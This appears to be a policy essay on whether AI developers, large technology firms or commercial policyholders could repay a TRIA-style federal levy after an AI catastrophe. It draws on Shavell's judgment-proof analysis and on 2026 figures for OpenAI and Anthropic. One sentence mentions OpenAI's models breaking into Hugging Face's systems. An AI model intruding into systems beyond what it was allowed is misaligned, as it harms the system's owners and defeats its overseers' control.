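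It is harder to predict whether the government would collect discretionary recoupment. After 2008, the President was required to seek repayment but could not impose the bank fee without 60 senators. Under TRIA, the Treasury Secretary could impose the discretionary surcharge without a Senate vote, which is a real advantage. But the law would not require the surcharge, so the Secretary would have to take responsibility for imposing it and could easily justify not doing so.

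Tepco's special contribution is a closer comparison, since its size also depends on a judgment about what the payer can afford. It has brought in some money, but slowly, and only from one state-controlled company. The Treasury would have to collect from millions of businesses, after an attack so costly that the law had excused them from repaying part of it. It would therefore be prudent to budget for recovering little of that money.

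## Whether AI developers could repay after a catastrophe

After a terrorist attack, most businesses that would owe TRIA's surcharge still need insurance and usually pay more for it. Commercial insurance prices were already rising before September 2001 and rose faster afterwards as insurers rebuilt lost capital, so a surcharge set as a percentage of premiums would have raised more money.

A levy on AI developers would depend on sales of the kind of product that caused the disaster. Customers might stop buying it, or the government might ban it. Japan faced this problem with Tepco, whose other reactors stayed shut for years while it owed money for the Fukushima accident.

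### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they own.

In Shavell's model, a person or company that might cause an accident (the injurer) spends x on precautions. Spending more lowers the probability of the accident, p(x). If the accident would do harm worth H, the best level of precaution for society is the one that minimises

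x + p(x) × H

Suppose the injurer has assets of y, which are less than H, and must pay for any accident, careless or not. If it cares only about average cost, it minimises

x + p(x) × y

The smaller y is, the less the injurer spends on precautions. These invented figures show the effect for an accident that does $100,000 of harm:

| | No precautions | Basic precautions | Thorough precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
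| Cost of precautions | 0 | $400 | $900 |
| Chance of an accident | 4 percent | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| Average cost to society | $4,000 | $2,400 | $1,900 |
| Average cost to an injurer with $30,000 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Average cost to an injurer with $5,000 | $200 | $500 | $950 |

Thorough precautions are best for society, but the injurer with $30,000 takes only basic ones and the injurer with $5,000 takes none. Some injurers will also start activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

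The problem is smaller if injurers owe money only when they have been careless. If courts expected thorough precautions, the injurer with $30,000 would take them, because they would cost $900 and remove its liability, while basic precautions would still cost it $1,000 on average. The injurer with $5,000 would still take none. The strict liability that Trout proposes for AI developers lacks this advantage, though he would also require them to insure against that liability.

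Without such a requirement, an injurer with few assets has little reason to buy insurance. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full coverage, seven-tenths of its premium would cover harm it would never have had to pay for itself. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but either rule may keep out some companies whose activities are worthwhile (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*).

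Shavell's 1986 model assumes that the injurer's assets stay intact until someone claims them. An AI catastrophe could destroy much of a developer's value before the government sent it a bill. Suppose the injurer has $30,000 in assets, and half of that is the value of its reputation, which the accident ruins. The injurer still loses all $30,000, so it has the same reason to be careful, but its victims can collect only $15,000. A high share price therefore shows that a developer has a lot to lose, but it is much weaker evidence that the government could collect from it after a catastrophe.

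### How the money could disappear

The developer responsible might fail because of lawsuits and lost sales. Trout points out that AI start-ups' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and skilled staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, so the staff could leave within weeks. Someone might buy the company's models, but probably not the one that caused the catastrophe.

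If one developer went out of business, its rivals could still pay. But they would struggle too if customers blamed the technology rather than one company's product. Developers train their models in similar ways, so customers could reasonably suspect that a failure in one company's model might happen in another's.

Regulators could also halt sales across the industry while they investigated. That might be the right decision, but it would stop the sales the government needed to tax. If the government were owed tens of billions of dollars, officials might feel pressure to let the products return too early.

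Investors could withdraw even if customers stayed. A developer that spends more than it earns needs investors' money to stay in business, so it cannot pay a levy for long without them. Developers might also move abroad, but if the levy were charged on sales to American customers, they would still owe it on any such sales.

In the worst cases, the disaster could disable the banks, payment systems or government agencies needed to collect any tax. The obvious remedies, charging more developers or waiting longer, help with some of these problems but not others:

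| What goes wrong | Would charging more developers help? | Would waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer responsible fails | Yes | Probably not |
| Customers leave the whole industry | No | Yes, if they return |
| Regulators halt sales | Only if some products stay on sale | Yes, if sales resume |
| Investors withdraw | Yes, if some developers are profitable | Possibly |
| Developers leave the country | Only if the new payers stay | Probably not |
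| The government cannot collect taxes | No | Only if it recovers |

### How fast the levy rate could rise

Suppose a company with 40 percent of the industry's revenue causes a catastrophe and fails, and the other developers lose half their sales. Their share of the industry's original revenue falls from 60 percent to 30 percent. To raise the same sum that the whole industry would have paid, the government must charge them 3.3 times the original rate, so a 3 percent levy rises to 10 percent.

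If f is the failed company's share of revenue and d is the share of sales that the survivors lose, the government must multiply the rate by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) × (1 − d))

| Failed company's share of revenue | Survivors lose no sales | Survivors lose 25 percent | Survivors lose 50 percent | Survivors lose 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None fails | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 percent | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
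| 40 percent | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 60 percent | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

By comparison, if a recession cut commercial insurance premiums by a fifth, the Treasury would have to multiply TRIA's surcharge rate by only 1.25.

Some of the failed company's customers might move to its rivals. If the survivors picked up half of its business before the market shrank by half, they would have 40 percent of the original revenue, and the rate would rise to 2.5 times its original level. But developers would probably pass part of a higher levy on to customers. Some of those customers would leave, and the government would have to raise the rate again.

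Congress could instead set each developer's debt as a fixed dollar amount based on its revenue before the accident, and not charge the survivors for the failed company's share. In the first example, the survivors' bill would then double as a percentage of their sales instead of rising 3.3 times, but the government would lose 40 percent of its money.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic could pay

Suppose the government pays out $50 billion after an AI catastrophe and must recover 140 percent of that amount, the rate TRIA uses. It would have to collect $70 billion, or $14 billion a year for five years.

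OpenAI and Anthropic are the two large developers that depend almost entirely on AI for their income. Their results for the third quarter of 2026 are in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's full operating loss and both companies' values are from Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The figures for OpenAI's commitments are from Dina (2026), *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*.

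| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109 percent | 15 percent |
| Commitments to future spending | About $665 billion | $895 billion |
| Value of the company | $1.25 trillion, in a funding round still open in December | $1.4 trillion on the stock market |

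The adjusted margins leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares. The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's revenue includes what cloud companies sell on its behalf, whereas OpenAI's excludes its partners' share of some such sales.

Together the two companies had about $27 billion in revenue in the quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. A levy of $14 billion a year would take 13 percent of that revenue. If they split the levy in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would owe about $8.8 billion a year and OpenAI $5.2 billion. Anthropic's share would use up most of its adjusted operating profit, which was about $10 billion a year at the quarter's pace, and OpenAI has no profit.

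These rates assume that neither company has lost sales. If OpenAI failed and Anthropic lost half its sales, Anthropic would have about $34 billion of yearly revenue left, and the levy would have to take 41 percent of it. If Anthropic failed and OpenAI lost half its sales, the levy would have to take 70 percent of OpenAI's remaining revenue. No company could pay either rate for long out of its sales.

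Anthropic could pay for a while from its savings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its cash, short-term investments and unused credit line came to $146.6 billion at the end of September. In November it raised another $81 billion by selling shares to the public for the first time (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The September total and the November proceeds together are more than three times the $70 billion the government would need.

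This is a big change from 2025, when Trout thought a sudden liability of $20 billion could plausibly bankrupt most AI start-ups. He saw Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, as a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money if its investors did not panic. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion without raising more money.

However, Anthropic has promised to spend almost four times as much as it has available, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. If its revenue halved and its operating expenses stayed at $17.5 billion a quarter, it would lose $9 billion a quarter. At that rate, the $146.6 billion would last about four years, and the money from the share sale about two more. Anthropic could probably cut some expenses, including the expensive computing power it buys under short-term contracts. But its long-term commitments would be harder to escape, and its lenders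 might cancel the credit line.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. In July it projected that it would use up $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 and spend $856 billion on computing power (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Its share of the levy, about $26 billion over five years, would increase that cash shortfall by less than a tenth. Investors who already expected to fund the shortfall might cover the levy too, but only if they still believed in the company after the catastrophe.

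Borrowing would be difficult too. OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026, but no major agency has rated its credit, which makes loans expensive. Its $665 billion of purchase commitments do not appear on its balance sheet as debt, but if it went bankrupt, the suppliers could compete with the government for its remaining assets. Congress could put the government's claim first, but suppliers and lenders would then demand better terms beforehand.

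### What happened in autumn 2026

AI companies can lose value at the same time even without a catastrophe. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that shares across the AI industry fell in autumn 2026 because investors worried about the industry's spending and about stricter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. By the end of October, it had cut its target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments during the sell-off, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). In early December, it was still trying to close the round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's value fell from $1.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion within about two weeks of its share sale.

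If the possibility of new rules can frighten investors, a ban after a disaster would probably frighten them much more. Developers would then find it hardest to raise money at the time the government asked them to repay it.

But investors distinguished between AI companies that same autumn. Anthropic sold its shares for more than the expected price while OpenAI was struggling to find buyers. Investors complained about OpenAI's opaque finances and heavy spending, and an investor in both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's share sale. After a catastrophe at one developer, some money might likewise move to a rival that looked safer.

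Share prices are also an imperfect guide to whether companies can pay a levy, which depends more on sales and cash. Both companies' revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, just before the sell-off, and OpenAI still expected its revenue to triple in 2027. The episode is fairly good evidence that new investment could largely stop across the industry, but it provides little evidence about whether customers would leave.

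### Larger companies could pay more

Google, Microsoft and Meta have other businesses to rely on. In mid-2025, Trout found that each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and he thought a $20 billion liability was extremely unlikely to be more than they could pay.

Suppose the three have combined revenue of $600 billion a year, a deliberately low estimate. A 2.3 percent levy on that revenue would raise the $14 billion. People would probably keep using search engines, office software and social networks after an AI catastrophe, so these companies might still be able to pay when OpenAI and Anthropic could not.

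The levy would have to apply to all of their revenue, though, because a levy on AI products alone would shrink along with the market for AI. A parent company might also put its AI business in a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary go bankrupt. Congress could prevent this by making the parent guarantee the debt.

The large companies would also suffer more from a smaller developer's failure than their separate accounts might suggest. OpenAI has promised to pay Microsoft and Amazon, among other suppliers, for computing power. If OpenAI failed, the two companies would lose income they were counting on and might be left with data centres they had built for it. They would probably survive, but they would have less money for the levy and a stronger argument for postponing it.

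Charging them would again raise the question of fairness. A search advertiser or an office worker's employer might end up paying for a disaster at a company that Google or Microsoft did not control. That is still easier to defend than charging the bakery, because Google and Microsoft develop AI themselves.

### Customers might stay

Many businesses would find it hard to stop using AI once they had reorganised their work around it. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50 percent in the quarter when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. But that incident was minor, so it is only weak evidence of how customers would react to a disaster that killed people or cost tens of billions of dollars.

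The industry has also been growing so fast that even a severe fall in revenue might not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue fell to 30 percent of its current level, it would still be about $8 billion a quarter, compared with about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Growth of 50 percent a quarter would return it to its current level in about nine months.

Growth that fast seems unlikely after a catastrophe, and the companies' costs and commitments have grown too. Still, a temporary loss of customers is a reason to delay the levy rather than write off the debt. This reasoning fails if customers have good reason to stay away for years or if regulators permanently ban the products.

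### Taking longer to pay

Repaying the $70 billion over 30 years instead of five would take about $2.3 billion a year without interest. That is about 7 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's reduced revenue of $32 billion a year, instead of 43 percent. Japan chose a similarly long schedule for the Fukushima debt.

Interest makes the long schedule much more expensive. At 4 percent a year, the two companies would have to pay about $4.0 billion a year for 30 years, or 12.5 percent of their reduced revenue.

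The interest also limits how much the companies can repay, however long they have. A levy of 10 percent on $32 billion of revenue raises about $3.2 billion a year, which at 4 percent would cover only the interest on a debt of $81 billion. A larger debt would keep growing unless sales recovered. Under the 140 percent rule, a government payout of about $58 billion would create an $81 billion debt.

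A long repayment schedule also requires companies that last. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so a 30-year debt would run far longer than either company has existed. If a newer developer replaced them, Congress would have to decide whether the new company should take on a debt from before it was founded.

### Moving the bill to AI users

The government could charge the people and businesses that use AI instead of developers, but a tax on purchases of AI services would not help much, because what customers spend is what developers earn. If sales fall by 70 percent, so does the amount the government can tax, whoever pays the tax.

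The government would raise more by charging AI users based on something other than their AI spending, such as their commercial insurance premiums. If it charged every commercial policyholder, as TRIA does, it would need a 4.3 percent surcharge to raise the $14 billion, and the bakery would again be among those paying.

This approach works as long as most of the economy outside AI is healthy and insurers can collect the money. Trout puts the surplus available to American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. If a catastrophe left them with losses close to that amount, many would fail, leaving fewer insurers to collect the surcharge and much less premium to apply it to.

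### How large a loss each group could repay

The table shows how much the government could recover from each group at a levy of 10 percent. A levy of that size equals about two-thirds of Anthropic's adjusted operating margin and is more than OpenAI can currently pay from its earnings. The insured loss figures are based on combined deductibles of $20 billion for the affected insurers, with the government paying 80 percent of losses above that amount, as under TRIA.

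| Who pays, and for how long | Yearly revenue or premium | Largest federal payment they could repay | Insured loss that would lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, with sales down to 30 percent, over 5 years | $32 billion | $12 billion | $34 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, with no loss of sales, over 5 years | $108 billion | $39 billion | $68 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, with sales down to 30 percent, over 30 years at 4 percent interest | $32 billion | $40 billion | $70 billion |
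| All commercial policyholders, over 5 years | $327 billion | $117 billion | $166 billion |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta, over 5 years | $600 billion | $214 billion | $288 billion |

Only the 30-year row includes interest. The last two rows also assume that the catastrophe does not reduce premiums or the large companies' revenue, an assumption that becomes less realistic as the loss grows. Doubling the rate to 20 percent would double every federal payment in the table, if the payers could afford it.

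These limits are rough. Specialist AI developers might be able to repay the government after an insured loss in the tens of billions of dollars. Above about $70 billion, the government would need a wider group of payers or a strong recovery in AI sales. At several hundred billion dollars, even the largest technology companies would struggle to repay the government within five years.

TRIA's $100 billion cap on insured losses rules out the last two rows. An AI program with the same cap would leave a debt that commercial policyholders or the largest technology companies could probably repay, but victims would bear the damage above the cap.

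### Losses that no levy can cover

A levy takes money from people and companies that can still pay and gives it to those who need it, or to the government that has already helped them. It therefore works only if much of the economy survives, along with a government that can collect taxes and a currency that people accept. A catastrophe that destroyed civilisation would leave none of these, so no levy could repay anyone, whether it fell on developers, policyholders or the whole population.

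Press coverage quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models could create "existential risks" to society. Trout accepts that insurance cannot compensate anyone for human extinction, but he would still charge developers premiums for that risk beforehand to give them a reason to reduce it.
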